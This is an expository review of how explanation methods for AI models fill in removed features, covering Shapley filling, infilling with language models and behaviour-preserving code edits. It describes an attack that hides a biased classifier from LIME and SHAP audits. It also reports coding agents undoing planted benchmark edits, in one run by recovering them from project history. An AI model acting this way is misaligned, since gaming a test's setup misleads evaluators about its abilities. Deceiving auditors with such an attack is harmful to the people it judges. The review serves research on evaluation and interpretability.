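Janzing and colleagues defend interventional filling with a causal argument. They distinguish the features of a real object from the numbers fed into the algorithm. Real features may depend on each other, but the algorithm's output depends only on the numbers it receives, and one of those can be set without changing the others. The result is Pearl's do-quantity, which equals the interventional average, so calculating it doesn't require knowing how the real features influence each other.

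Janzing and colleagues criticized the theory behind SHAP, the standard software for Shapley explanations. SHAP's creators had defined v with conditional filling but used interventional filling in the code as an approximation, because it is much easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that interventional filling is the right definition, and they wrote partly to stop others from "improving" the software by making it more conditional.

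They also ran experiments on linear models, which multiply each feature by a coefficient and add up the results. They treated a feature's coefficient times the difference between its value and its average as its true credit, and interventional filling came closer to this than conditional filling did. The result adds little to the argument, because interventional filling computes exactly that product for a linear model.

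### The case for real data

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) defend conditional filling in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. They count it as an advantage that two models get identical explanations if their outputs are identical on the data manifold, the region of possible inputs that real data occupy.

To see why, suppose x1 in the bracket example is a person's sex and x2 is another fact that always matches it. A company can replace the model x1 with the model x2 without changing any decisions. The interventional credit for sex then falls from 0.5 to 0, while the conditional credit stays at 0.25. The interventional credit correctly shows whether the program reads the sex field, but not whether its decisions vary with sex.

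Frye and colleagues did something similar with census data. They trained a neural network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The original and retrained networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. The retrained network's interventional credit for sex was zero, while the conditional credits were similar for both networks.

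Another of their experiments has a known correct explanation. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all the features had similar values, and in the other 1%, the first five features took the opposite value from the rest. An isolation forest, a standard outlier detector, classified every point correctly, so an explanation of an outlier should give the most credit to the first five features. Interventional explanations didn't give them the most credit for a quarter of the outliers when the data had little noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional filling made far fewer errors.

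The filling caused this by mixing features from different points, which broke the agreement among them, so the detector correctly flagged many of the mixtures as outliers. Removing the odd features was supposed to show how the detector treats a normal point, but it often produced a new outlier. Frye and colleagues add that a neural network may behave arbitrarily so far from its training data, so interventional filling is a poor way to study even how the network's formula depends on each feature.

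### An attack on the explanations

If a program can tell the explainer's inputs from real ones, it can treat them differently. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built classifiers that do this. Each has three parts:

- a biased classifier that decides only by a sensitive feature such as race;
- a harmless classifier that decides by one or two unrelated "decoy" features;
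- a detector, trained to tell real records from the altered ones that the explanation method produces.

The program uses the biased classifier for records that look real and the harmless one for the rest. Slack and colleagues tested it on three datasets: COMPAS, with records of 6,172 defendants in Florida; Communities and Crime, with data on 1,994 American communities; and German Credit, with 1,000 loan applicants. The table shows how often the attack displaced the sensitive feature from the top rank in the explanation.

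| Dataset | LIME, one decoy | SHAP, one decoy | SHAP, two decoys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 67% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | not tested |

SHAP did better with two decoys because its credits must add up to a fixed total. When no single feature explains the output, the credit spreads over several, and neither decoy reliably ranks first.

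The programs built to fool LIME made the same decisions as the biased classifier on every held-out record. But those built to fool SHAP matched it on 91% of records in COMPAS, 80% in German Credit and 75% in Communities and Crime, so they did not behave as intended on some real records.

The harmless classifier in these programs is a hidden pathway that real records rarely reach, but it largely determines the explanation. The credits may accurately describe how the whole program behaves on altered records and still be badly wrong about how it treats people. The attack also depends on the detector being able to separate altered records from real ones. When it couldn't, both LIME and SHAP ranked race first. Realistic filling should therefore make the attack much harder, but an auditor who used only realistic records might never learn that the program had a second classifier.

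Most developers don't build such programs, so we can learn little from the attack about how often ordinary explanations mislead. But it proves that an explanation based on unnatural inputs can't be used to establish that a model is fair on natural ones.

### Explaining the model or the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that neither way of filling in the missing features is right in general, and gives an example for each.

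In the first case, a bank refuses a loan and the applicant wants to know what would change its decision, so the explanation should be true to the bank's model. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict loan defaults and ranked each applicant's features by interventional and by conditional Shapley values. They then followed each ranking, setting up to ten features to their averages, one after another. The predicted risk fell much more with the interventional ranking. Following the conditional ranking wasted steps on features that were only correlated with the ones the model used.

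The other example is a biologist looking for genes that affect the response to a cancer drug. The biologist uses the model only as a tool, so the explanation should be true to the data. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional credits recovered more of the 40 genes because they also gave credit to genes the model had dropped. But with a less sparse model, interventional filling also spread credit across correlated genes, so a better model can provide some of the benefit of conditional filling.

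Conditional filling can even give credit to a feature that the model never receives. Chen and colleagues trained a model on age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict death within five years. When they added body mass index to the explanation, it got credit because it correlates with those features. They think this can help detect bias that works through proxies, but they consider interventional filling the better choice for most explanations of AI models.

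Frye and colleagues favour the other side, but one of their results supports this division. Using survey data on ten drugs, they trained a separate model for each of the 1,024 possible sets of features and measured how much accuracy each feature added. The results matched the conditional credits of a single fixed model. They also show that, as a model approaches perfect prediction, its conditional credits come to depend only on the data. The credits are then useful for studying the data but can no longer be used to explain how this particular model works.

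*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) offers a compromise that sets the kept features by intervention and then discards any filled-in input that falls off the manifold. In the bracket example, this removes (1,0) and (0,1), and both credits for f return to 0.25. The compromise may help when features are loosely related, but it can't separate two tokens that always match.

The dispute is still open. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes conditional filling as the standard. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) uses interventional filling by default and repeats the analysis with conditional filling.

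### Tokens in language models

Shapley values can be easier to compute with interventional filling than with conditional filling. In *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) studied weighted automata, simple models that score a string of symbols by multiplying one matrix per symbol. For these models, interventional values can be computed efficiently under broad assumptions about the data, while conditional values are intractable. For neural networks, both are intractable in general, so researchers have to approximate them.

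Models usually choose their words partly at random when they generate text, and *llmSHAP* (2025) notes that some of the guarantees of Shapley values can then fail. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) finds no well-founded theory of Shapley values for open-ended answers.

A classifier's single score is easier to divide up. In *Shapley in Context*, Chen and Guo (2026) divide the score of FinBERT, a version of BERT that rates financial text from −1 to 1. They fill absent phrases from one fixed reference text, a special case of interventional filling. "The company reported strong earnings for this quarter" scores 0.94, and their reference, "The company reported financial statement for this year", scores −0.04. Of the 0.98 difference, "strong" gets 0.95, "earnings" 0.05 and "for this quarter" −0.02. Texts that mix phrases from the two sentences are slightly odd,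 such as "strong financial statement", but readable. The credits account only for the difference from this reference, and a more negative one would give different numbers.

Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, tried both fillings on a BERT classifier that labels "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. Both often misplaced "plot" and "but" relative to a reference ranking, which Lu selected by testing suggestions from language researchers. One conditional filling replaced "confusing" with "brief". The classifier gave "plot is fun but brief" a 3% chance of being negative and "practice is fun but brief" a 51% chance. Keeping "plot" therefore seems to count strongly against a negative label, but much of the difference may come from "practice". Lu recommends replacements that carry no information about the label, which addresses a problem that neither filling solves. However,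 Lu's reference ranking is less certain than the known answer for a formula like f = x1.

Some impossible inputs come from splitting the text too finely. *TabSHAP* (2026) explains models that read table rows written out as text. Deleting the "5" from "Age: 50" would leave "Age: 0", so *TabSHAP* removes each field as a whole. Treating tokens that constrain each other as one player avoids such inputs, but it no longer shows which token mattered. In the bracket example, the pair would get a credit of 0.5 under each of f, g and h.

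A generative model can also supply its own conditional distribution. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) removes one prompt token at a time and averages the response's probability over every token in the vocabulary as a replacement, weighting each by its probability under the model given the rest of the prompt. The score is the logarithm of P(response | full prompt) / P(response | prompt with that token unknown). It isn't a Shapley value, because the method never removes several tokens together.

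This score would be zero for both brackets if applied to f in the bracket example, since each can be recovered from the other. A score of zero can therefore mean that the model ignores a token or that the token is redundant. Shilpika and colleagues tested eight small models on seven prompts. In the newer models, most tokens with scores near zero were easy to guess from the rest of the prompt. They say their method describes the distribution of text a model has learned, not how the model reaches its decisions.

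## Filling a gap with likely tokens

Shilpika and colleagues score a prompt token by averaging over likely replacements for it. Two groups had proposed this form of infilling for text classifiers in 2020 to avoid the broken sentences that deletion leaves.

Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, illustrate the problem by replacing a comma. A classifier rates "It's also, clearly, great fun." as positive with 97.9% confidence. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowers this to 89.0%, so the comma seems to matter. Replacing it with "a" leaves the confidence at 97.7%. The word "not" would lower it to 45.7%, but "not" is very unlikely in that position.

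### Averaging over replacements

The procedure has four steps:

1. Replace one token with a mask token.
2. Run BERT to get the likelihood of each word in its vocabulary at that position.
3. Put each likely word into the gap and run the classifier on the resulting text.
4. Average the classifier's outputs, weighting each by the word's likelihood.

Only BERT receives the mask token. The classifier always receives a complete text.

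Let f(x) be the classifier's probability for its chosen label on the original text, p(v) the likelihood of word v in the gap, and f(v) the classifier's output with v in the gap. The average is m = Σ p(v) × f(v), summed over the vocabulary. The two groups compare it with f(x) in different ways:

- Harbecke and Alt: importance = f(x) − m;
- Kim and colleagues: importance = log₂[f(x)/(1 − f(x))] − log₂[m/(1 − m)].

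The second formula uses log-odds, which make a fall from 99% to 98% count for more than a fall from 51% to 50%. BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 entries, so Kim and colleagues skip words with a likelihood below 0.00001. That leaves 791 words per gap on average and hardly changes the scores.

Suppose a classifier gives "clearly great fun" a positive score of 0.95, and we want to know how much "great" contributes.

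| Filler | Likelihood | Positive score | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| great | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| good | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| no | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| **Average** | | | **0.87** |

Harbecke and Alt's formula gives "great" an importance of 0.95 − 0.87 = 0.08. Kim and colleagues' formula gives about 1.5 on the log-odds scale.

### Words that the context gives away

"Great" scores only 8 points largely because the infiller puts it straight back 60% of the time. The other two fillers average 0.75, which is 20 points below the original score, but they have only 40% of the weight. In general, if p is the likelihood of the original word, Harbecke and Alt's formula is equivalent to:

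importance = (1 − p) × [f(x) − average over the other fillers].

The term in square brackets can't exceed 1, so if the infiller predicts a word with 98% likelihood, the word's importance is at most 2 points, even if the classifier's decision depends entirely on that word. The researcher has removed the word, but the infiller can still predict it from the context.

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) found in *Double Trouble* that BERT's top guess for a missing word was the original word about 49 to 65% of the time across three datasets. In one of their examples, a classifier correctly answers that "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff" contradicts a sentence about people preparing cars for racing. BERT can predict "hot", "air" and "balloons" from the rest of the text with likelihoods of 99.97%, 98.77% and 96.28%, and all three words get scores near zero. The scores stayed near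 zero each of the three times Pham and colleagues randomised the classifier's weights.

In the master's thesis *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, Harbecke (2021) defends low scores for predictable words because they add little information. They do add little to the text, since a reader could easily restore a missing "hot". But as with the matching brackets, the scores can't show whether the classifier depends on "hot" or on the words that predict it.

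Leaving the original word out of the average would raise the importance of "great" to a reasonable 20 points, but it wouldn't solve the problem for "hot", whose alternatives have a combined likelihood of 0.03%. Pham and colleagues point out that using those alternatives would bring back the implausible text that infilling was meant to avoid. They suggest that infilling may work better on whole phrases. Removing "hot air balloons" as a unit would prevent the infilling model from predicting each word from the others, but the phrase would get a single score instead of one for each word.

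Leakage also complicates the evidence for infilling. Kim and colleagues found that words tagged as neutral in sentiment scored an average of 0.053 with infilling and 0.175 with zero vectors, and they count the lower figure as a success. But many neutral words, such as "the", are easy to predict, so leakage would lower their scores whether or not the classifier used them.

Their main test took the words each explanation method scored highest, replaced them with BERT's suggestions, and measured how quickly the classifier's confidence fell. The method that used infilling beat those that used zero vectors or the unknown-word token. Pham and colleagues reproduced this result, then changed the test to delete the words instead. Deletion now came first and infilling last. In each test, the best explanation method was the one that removed words the same way the test did.

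They therefore used other measures, including retraining the classifier and comparing the scores with words that people had highlighted. They found no evidence that infilling was better than deleting one word at a time. One reason is that deleting a single word lowered accuracy by only 1.1 to 4.9 points across the three datasets, compared with 0.2 to 4.9 for replacing the word.

LIME deletes about half the words in each altered copy of a text, which lowered accuracy by 16 to 26 points. When Pham and colleagues filled these gaps with words predicted by BERT, LIME did slightly but consistently better in the retraining tests, but it didn't agree better with people's highlights. Infilling seems most useful when many words are missing, although it did poorly in Hase and colleagues' accuracy test, which penalised fillers that changed a text's meaning.

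### Scores that depend on the fillers

An infilling score compares a word with its likely replacements. In one of Harbecke's examples, a classifier rates "good film, but very glum" as positive with 98% confidence. Out of 100 draws from BERT, 26 replaced "glum" with "bad", which lowered the classifier's positive score to 0.3%. "Glum" therefore counts as evidence for a positive rating. This is reasonable if the question is why the review scored higher than one ending in "bad", but a reader who sees only the score will probably misunderstand it. Publishing the fillers next to the scores would help.

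The word "film" also gets credit in this example, because fillers such as "idea" and "news" led to negative ratings. "Good idea, but very glum" is acceptable English, but the classifier was trained on film reviews, and this isn't one. A filler that is likely according to the infiller can still fall outside the training distribution of the model being explained.

Kim and colleagues trained BERT further on film reviews to bring the two distributions closer together. In one comparison, the score for "film" fell from 0.256 to 0.007 and the score for "movie" from 0.631 to 0.321. They consider the new scores more accurate, since neither word expresses a sentiment. However, the classifier was the same in both cases, so the change came entirely from the infiller. The scores may have fallen partly because the fillers improved, and partly because the retrained BERT predicts "film" more confidently,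 which lowers the score through leakage.

Infilling is least suitable for classifiers that judge whether a sentence is natural. Harbecke tested it on a classifier that labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. In "The person confessed responsible", BERT replaced "confessed" with "was", which repaired the sentence and changed the label. The method can therefore find the word that makes a sentence ungrammatical. But likely fillers rarely break a correct sentence, so it usually misses the words that a correct sentence depends on. The average importance of a word was 0.275 in ungrammatical sentences and only 0.038 in grammatical ones.

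### Searching for an edit to a program

Cito, Murali and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code*, used infilling to search for a replacement that changes the model's prediction, without averaging. They worked at Facebook with BERT-like models that check diffs, which are proposed changes to a program's code. One model predicts whether a diff will slow the software down. A developer warned of a slowdown needs to know which part of the diff triggered the warning.

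They define an explanation as an edit to the program that meets three conditions:

1. The model's prediction changes.
2. The true answer changes as well.
3. The edited program is natural, meaning that it comes from the same distribution as the original.

The second condition separates an explanation from an adversarial attack. If an edit removes the warning but leaves the program just as slow, the edit has exposed a mistake by the model. The algorithm can't enforce this condition because it has no access to the true answer, but Cito and colleagues argue that an accurate model will usually meet it if the edited code is natural.

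This argument is weaker than it seems because the search keeps only the edits that change the prediction. Suppose it tries 1,000 natural edits, of which 10 would fix the slowdown, and the model classifies about 98% of them correctly. The warning would correctly disappear for about 10 edits and wrongly disappear for about 20, so two-thirds of the explanations would be mistakes despite the model's accuracy. Cito and colleagues still find such mistakes useful because, in their experience, a nonsensical explanation is often a sign that the original prediction was wrong.

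The search starts with single tokens. It masks a token, gets likely replacements from a masked language model and runs the classifier on each edited diff. Any replacement that changes the prediction becomes an explanation. If none does, the algorithm keeps the token as a candidate, adds a second token to the most promising candidate, and tries replacing both. It keeps adding tokens for up to a set number of rounds. Small diffs take about 30 seconds and very large ones up to 10 minutes.

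Leakage does less harm in this search than when averaging over replacements. If the infiller produces the original token, the prediction stays the same and the search moves on to the next candidate. However, one successful replacement reveals little about how the model would respond to others.

When the algorithm replaces an identifier, such as the name of a variable or class, it replaces every occurrence. Cito and colleagues added this rule after engineers told them that partial replacements were neither plausible nor useful. Without the rule, the model might react to the broken program instead of the new name.

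Cito and colleagues use an illustrative diff to show why they want natural edits. The diff replaces genStoreHandle, an optimised function, with the general-purpose genHandle, and also changes what the program returns. The model predicts a slowdown. Replacing genHandle with genSimple removes this prediction, which suggests that the call to genHandle caused it. Replacing the returned value with "await 5" could also remove the prediction, but "await" tells a program to wait for a task to finish, and 5 is not a task. They reject this edit because the model never learned from code like it, and because the edit identifies the wrong line as the cause.

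The "await 5" edit would still be good evidence that nonsense can switch off the warning, which the model's developers might want to know. The genSimple edit supports the claim that, in more ordinary code, the warning depends on which function the program calls there. It doesn't show that genHandle is slow, or that genSimple would do the same job.

### Small trials with engineers

Three software engineers and research scientists at Facebook looked at explanations for 30 predictions. They found 25 of the explanations (83.3%) useful, including nine very useful ones. In 26 cases (86.6%), they also correctly judged whether the model's prediction was right. Cito and colleagues don't report how well the participants would have done without the explanations, so we can't tell from the second figure how much the explanations helped. One participant warned that an explanation might simply confirm what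 the prediction had already led them to believe.

Some of the unhelpful explanations contained irrational edits. In one, the infiller replaced a method call with a call to a method that the class didn't have. The name was likely given the surrounding code, but a program filled in with likely tokens may still fail to run. Another explanation changed too many places at once, which can happen when the algorithm replaces every occurrence of a name.

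In a separate comparison, Cito and colleagues used a model that detects whether untrusted data can spread through a program. They sampled 30 diffs for which experts had written down their reasons and dropped those without an explanation of at most five tokens, which left 11. They then compared infilling with a method that removes tokens until the prediction changes. An explanation had to match the experts' reasons to win, and if both methods' explanations matched, the shorter one won. Infilling won on nine diffs, token removal won on one, and they tied on one.

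Two of the paper's authors judged the matches. Infilling had found an explanation for all 11 diffs, while token removal had found none for four of them, so the selection probably favoured infilling. Infilling also gets more attempts, because it can try many replacements for a token that token removal can only delete. It produced 392 explanations in total, while token removal produced 102. The results suggest that infilling often finds edits that make sense to experts. They are weaker evidence about what the model relies on, since a model can give the same answer as the experts for different reasons.

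### Large language models as infillers

Researchers still use small masked models. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) compares its method with ReAGent, which explains generated text by replacing input tokens with RoBERTa's predictions. But a large language model can fill a gap with a whole phrase and follow instructions about the result. *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?* (2025) prompts the model to fill each gap in a review so that the overall sentiment becomes positive and the sentence still flows.

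*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write 20 altered copies of each text for LIME. Half should keep the classifier's label and half should change it. Claude must leave the unmasked words unchanged, because free paraphrasing would change syntax, tone and vocabulary together. For copies meant to change the label, the prompt also forbids synonyms for important words, since replacing "terrible" with "poor" would leave a review negative.

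They tested the method on 150 texts by measuring how well its word rankings matched the words people marked as important. A random ranking scores about 0.5. The last column of the table shows one minus ordinary LIME's score, which is what LIME would have scored with its ranking reversed.

| Task | LIME | LIME-LLM | LIME reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film-review sentiment | 0.510 | 0.681 | 0.490 |
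| Hateful or offensive posts | 0.336 | 0.627 | 0.664 |
| Ungrammatical sentences | 0.255 | 0.598 | 0.745 |

Mihaila and colleagues attribute LIME's low score on ungrammatical sentences to a lack of signal in broken text. But with no signal, LIME would have scored about 0.5, which is chance. Its scores were so low that reversing its ranking beats LIME-LLM on two of the three tasks. Something systematic must have pushed LIME's scores below chance, perhaps the way the test handled positive and negative importance, so the gap between the methods is poor evidence that fluent text helps.

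Instructions also give the infiller more influence over the explanation. LIME-LLM tends to mask words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words, and then requests replacements that reverse the label. The resulting ranking may partly reflect which words usually carry sentiment, and such a ranking would score well against the words people highlight even if the classifier used other words.

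For code, *VISION* (2025) uses a large language model to make minimal edits to programs, then trains a security-flaw detector on pairs of original and edited programs. The paper warns that some edits may be unrealistic and proposes checking them with formal verification, which mathematically proves properties of a program. This could catch calls to methods that don't exist, which a likelihood score can miss.

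Some researchers avoid infilling. For a model trained throughout on masked text, such as the one in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a mask token is natural input. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) warns that unconstrained edits by language models can drift away from natural data, and instead compares each input with similar ones from the same dataset. These comparisons suit the paper's aim of testing whether a model's explanations of its own answers help predict its behaviour, but they can't isolate the effect of a single word because two similar inputs may differ in several features at once.

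## Renaming variables and reordering statements in programs

When an infilling model rewrites part of a program, the result may not run, or it may run but behave differently. Researchers can avoid both problems by making only edits that preserve the program's behaviour. They can check such an edit by running both versions on the same inputs and comparing the results, whereas they can't fully confirm that a reworded sentence keeps its meaning.

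If renaming variables or reordering statements doesn't change a program's results, the correct answers to most questions about the program also stay the same. When a model answers correctly before such an edit and incorrectly afterwards, the edit caused the mistake, but it is harder to tell which feature of the edit was responsible.

### What counts as the same behaviour

Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019) used such edits to attack models in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*. One target was code2vec, a network that predicts a suitable name for a piece of Java code. For code that sorts an array, it predicted "sort" with a probability of 98.54%. Renaming the variable "array" to "ttypes" changed the prediction to "contains", at 99.97%. Adding an unused variable called "upperhexdigits" to the original code changed it to "escape", at 100%.

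The attack uses gradients to choose a promising name, substitutes it, and runs the model on the new program. In its most successful setting, it produced the chosen wrong answer 89% of the time. The attack searches for names that cause wrong answers, so this figure doesn't measure how often an ordinary renaming would change a prediction.

Yefet and colleagues only renamed variables and added unused code, because both edits are safe without analyzing what the program does. Researchers who make larger edits usually check them with tests. In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) applied each of 14 edits everywhere it fitted in three large Python projects. Each project had about 10,000 to 20,000 tests, and every test gave the same result as before. This is strong evidence that the edits preserved the programs' behavior, but not proof, since tests cover only some possible inputs.

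Whether behaviour has changed also depends on what the tests check. One edit in *HEJ-Robust* (Rabbi and Yang, 2026), a benchmark of faulty Java programs, adds a line that prints "log". This changes the printed output, but the tests check only return values. Another edit puts a statement inside a block that catches errors. The paper's example wraps "int r = f(s);" and ignores any error. The edited program behaves like the original only if f never fails and no line after the block uses r, because Java discards r at the end of the block.

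### Four edits and three criteria

Hooda and colleagues start with correct Python solutions to programming problems. They edit each solution, cut the original and edited versions at the same place, and ask a model to finish both. A completion is correct if the finished program passes the problem's tests.

| Edit | What changes | Safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| If-else flip | The condition becomes its opposite and the two branches trade places. | Skip conditions that call methods, which might change the program's state. |
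| Independent swap | Two statements trade places. | Use data-flow analysis to confirm that neither affects the other. |
| Definition-use break | A variable gets a new name from its second assignment onwards. | Trace which later lines use that assignment, and rename them all. |
| Renaming | Variables get random five-character names or trade names with each other. | Rename every occurrence, but leave function parameters alone because other code may refer to them by name. |

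Data-flow analysis traces where a program sets each value and where it reads it. It would allow "price = 20" and "rate = 0.1" to trade places, but not "price = 20" and "tax = price * 0.1". It also identifies the chains that the third edit breaks:

```
total = price + tax
print(total)
total = price - discount
print(total)
```

The last two lines never use the first value of "total". Renaming the variable to "qhzwk" in those two lines leaves the output unchanged.

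Hooda and colleagues set three criteria for an edit, which are correctness, validity and specificity. Correctness means that the edited program still solves the problem, which they check by running its tests. Validity means that the edited program is legal code and resembles what developers write.

The definition-use break has poor specificity because it separates two uses of one name and also puts a meaningless name into the program, and either change could cause a failure. A descriptive name such as "reduced_price" would help tell the two causes apart.

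For each program, they calculate:

mutation effect = |A(edited) − A(original)|

Here A is 1 if the model's completion passes the tests and 0 if it fails. The average effect is the share of programs for which A differs between the two versions, leaving out programs where the model fails both. Suppose a model passes both versions of 48 programs, fails both versions of 40, and passes only one version of 12. The average effect is 12/60, or 20%, although the edit changed the outcome for 12% of all 100 programs.

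The formula also counts an edit that turns a wrong completion into a correct one the same as an edit that does the reverse. Hooda and colleagues interpret a large effect as worse performance, but it could include many improvements.

The ten models tested included Llama 2 and PaLM 2. Average effects ranged from 4.8% for swapping statements to 34.1% for breaking definition-use chains. The models are now old, so these scores are mainly of historical interest.

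### Working code can still be strange

Tests can confirm that an edited program works, but not that it is as natural as the original. Hooda and colleagues found signs of this problem when they counted comparison operators in the training data of StarCoder, one of the models they studied. The operator "==" (equal) appeared 3.9 times as often as "!=" (not equal). Flipping "==" to "!=" lowered the share of correct completions by 13.2 percentage points, while the reverse flip lowered it by 7.4. Similarly, ">" appeared 3.8 times as often as "<=", and flipping ">" to "<=" lowered the share by 16.9 points, compared with 1.5 for the reverse.

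Both directions preserve behaviour equally well, but one does much more harm. Poor handling of conditions alone would not obviously explain this difference. Part of the effect probably comes from moving towards rarer code.

Random names raise the same problem. Hooda and colleagues defend them because obfuscated and minified programs, whose names have been hidden or shortened, often contain such strings. That is true, but minification is mostly used for JavaScript, and their programs are in Python. Obfuscated code also doesn't make their edited programs natural, because these mix random variable names with descriptive function and parameter names. After a definition-use break, a single random name may appear in an otherwise ordinary program.

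Rabbi and Yang try to avoid strange names by using two code models to suggest replacements that fit the context. They rename one identifier per program, for example changing "temp" to "count". They argue that any drop in performance then reflects a lack of robustness rather than unnatural code. They tested five older repair models, giving each ten attempts per bug. Renaming a local variable lowered the success rate by 50.5 to 57.3% in relative terms.

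The reported percentages seem to contain an arithmetic error. The paper gives success rates of 12.5% and 22.2% for an edit that applied to only seven bugs, but no whole number of repaired bugs out of seven gives either rate. The rates equal 1/8 and 2/9, as if the number of repaired bugs had been added to the total before dividing. The rates for the 100 bugs in the local-variable test fit the same pattern. If the same error affected them, the model CodeT5-base went from 33 repaired bugs to 14, a fall of 58% instead of the reported 50.5%.

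Using natural names still doesn't show what caused the drop, because replacing a random name with a plausible one can make the code less strange but more misleading. "Count", for example, is a familiar name but a poor description of a variable that holds a temporary value. Renaming parameters by the same method had little effect, with changes between −5.9% and +4.7%, so a general sensitivity to new names can't fully explain the drop.

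### Misleading names and unfamiliar names

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) designed the Face/Off test, which helps distinguish failures caused by relying on names from those caused by unfamiliar code. They gave each function several sets of names, including placeholders such as "var0" and names from an unrelated donor function. If unfamiliarity alone causes failures, placeholders should cause about as many as the donor's names. If a model relies on what names mean, the donor's names should cause more failures and shift its answers towards what the donor function does.

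In one experiment, models received a function and two descriptions, one of that function and one of the donor, and had to choose the description that matched the function. The table shows their accuracy.

| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Donor's names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
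| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

For three of the four models, placeholder names barely changed accuracy, while the donor's names lowered it by 20 to 25 points, so unfamiliar names alone can't explain the drop. The test offered only two descriptions, so every error counted as a choice of the donor's description. Adding a third, unrelated description would have made the test stronger.

The models' free-text summaries are consistent with this. When a program used the donor's names, the summaries resembled the donor's description more than a random one, but the correct description most of all. In a completion example, GPT-3.5-turbo had to finish a function that computes how far numbers lie from their average. It succeeded when placeholders replaced the names, but wrote code to count even and odd numbers when the function was called "even_odd_count".

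In the full completion test, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 86.2% of problems with the original names, 89.4% with placeholders and 57.5% with the donor's names. All four models did better with placeholders than with natural names similar to the originals. This weakens the case for naturalness-aware renaming, since a plausible name can do more harm than an obviously artificial one. Older results from Hooda and colleagues also fit this, since shuffling a program's own names had a larger effect than using random strings in 17 of 20 combinations of model and dataset.

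Familiarity still seems to matter. Shen and colleagues trained CodeT5 to summarise code, using either the original programs or an equal mix of originals and versions with placeholder names. The mixed training narrowed the gap between its scores on original and placeholder code from 5.9 points to 3.4, without lowering its score on original code. But the model may also have learned to rely more on the program's structure, so the improvement can't all be attributed to familiarity.

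Relying on names can be reasonable, because a good name is evidence of what a function is for. A model asked to describe the function loses that evidence when the name is removed. Shen and colleagues therefore ran a control with 317 Python variables whose types, such as number or text, were clear from the surrounding code. When they renamed only the variable in question, accuracy changed by at most 3.2 points, in no consistent direction.

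A much more thorough renaming had a large effect on a related task. In *Evaluating Program Semantics Reasoning with Type Inference in System F*, He, Yang and colleagues (2025) built TF-Bench from 188 functions in the standard library of Haskell, a language with strict types. The model must state what types of value a function accepts and returns. The prompt gives the types of all the functions it calls, so the answer doesn't depend on informative names. The rewritten version replaces every meaningful name, including type names such as "Int", with labels such as "T1" and "f1". A compiler checks both the rewritten tasks and the answers. The accuracy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on the rewritten tasks, fell from 90.42% to 55.85%.

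This drop has several possible causes. Models may have recalled the types of these famous functions from training data, relied on the names, or struggled with code full of numbered labels. Letting Gemini 2.5 Flash reason before answering raised its score from 30.3% to 51.1% on the rewritten tasks and from 78.2% to 83.5% on the originals. Much of its difficulty with the rewritten tasks was therefore in working out answers that could still be derived from the code.

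### Agents that notice the edits

A coding agent is a model that can search a project, edit its files and run commands. Mahmud and colleagues gave agents 54 real software problems from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. They combined four models from 2025 and 2026 with two scaffolds, the software that connects a model to its tools, for a total of 16 configurations across the two benchmarks.

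An agent may solve a problem on one run and fail on the next, so each agent was run 20 times on the original project and once on each of 20 edited variants. Repeated runs on the same variant would show only how much the agent's results vary from run to run. Using a new variant for each run also samples different edits, which gives a better estimate of their average effect for the same number of runs.

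The success rate fell in 13 of the 16 configurations, by up to 6.7 points. The 95% interval excluded zero in six configurations, compared with about one expected by chance. The effect also depended on the scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen 3.6-27B lost 0.2 points with a simple scaffold and 5.5 with a more elaborate one. A few problems can dominate such averages, and three accounted for about two-thirds of the 6.7-point drop.

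The edits preserved the program's behaviour, but some changed the agent's task. Two kinds of edit inserted unused code containing keywords from the problem description, which added misleading results to the agent's searches. In one case, this distracted Claude Opus 4.5 from the relevant code. That failure is evidence about how the agent searches, not about whether it understands what the program does.

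Agents also noticed the edits and often restored the original project when it contained too much planted code, so Mahmud and colleagues limited the amount. Even so, in one run MiniMax M2.5 found the edits in the project's history and undid them before writing its final changes. Success after undoing the edits would not show that the agent can work with the edited code.

### Losses hidden by gains

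Edits can also break many correct answers without lowering accuracy. Aditi (2026) tested this on chip-design code in *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations*. The models had to write assertions, which are formal statements of when a circuit must set a signal to a given value. For the code "if a, set x to y; otherwise, if b, set x to z", the assertion for the second case must require b to be true and a to be false.

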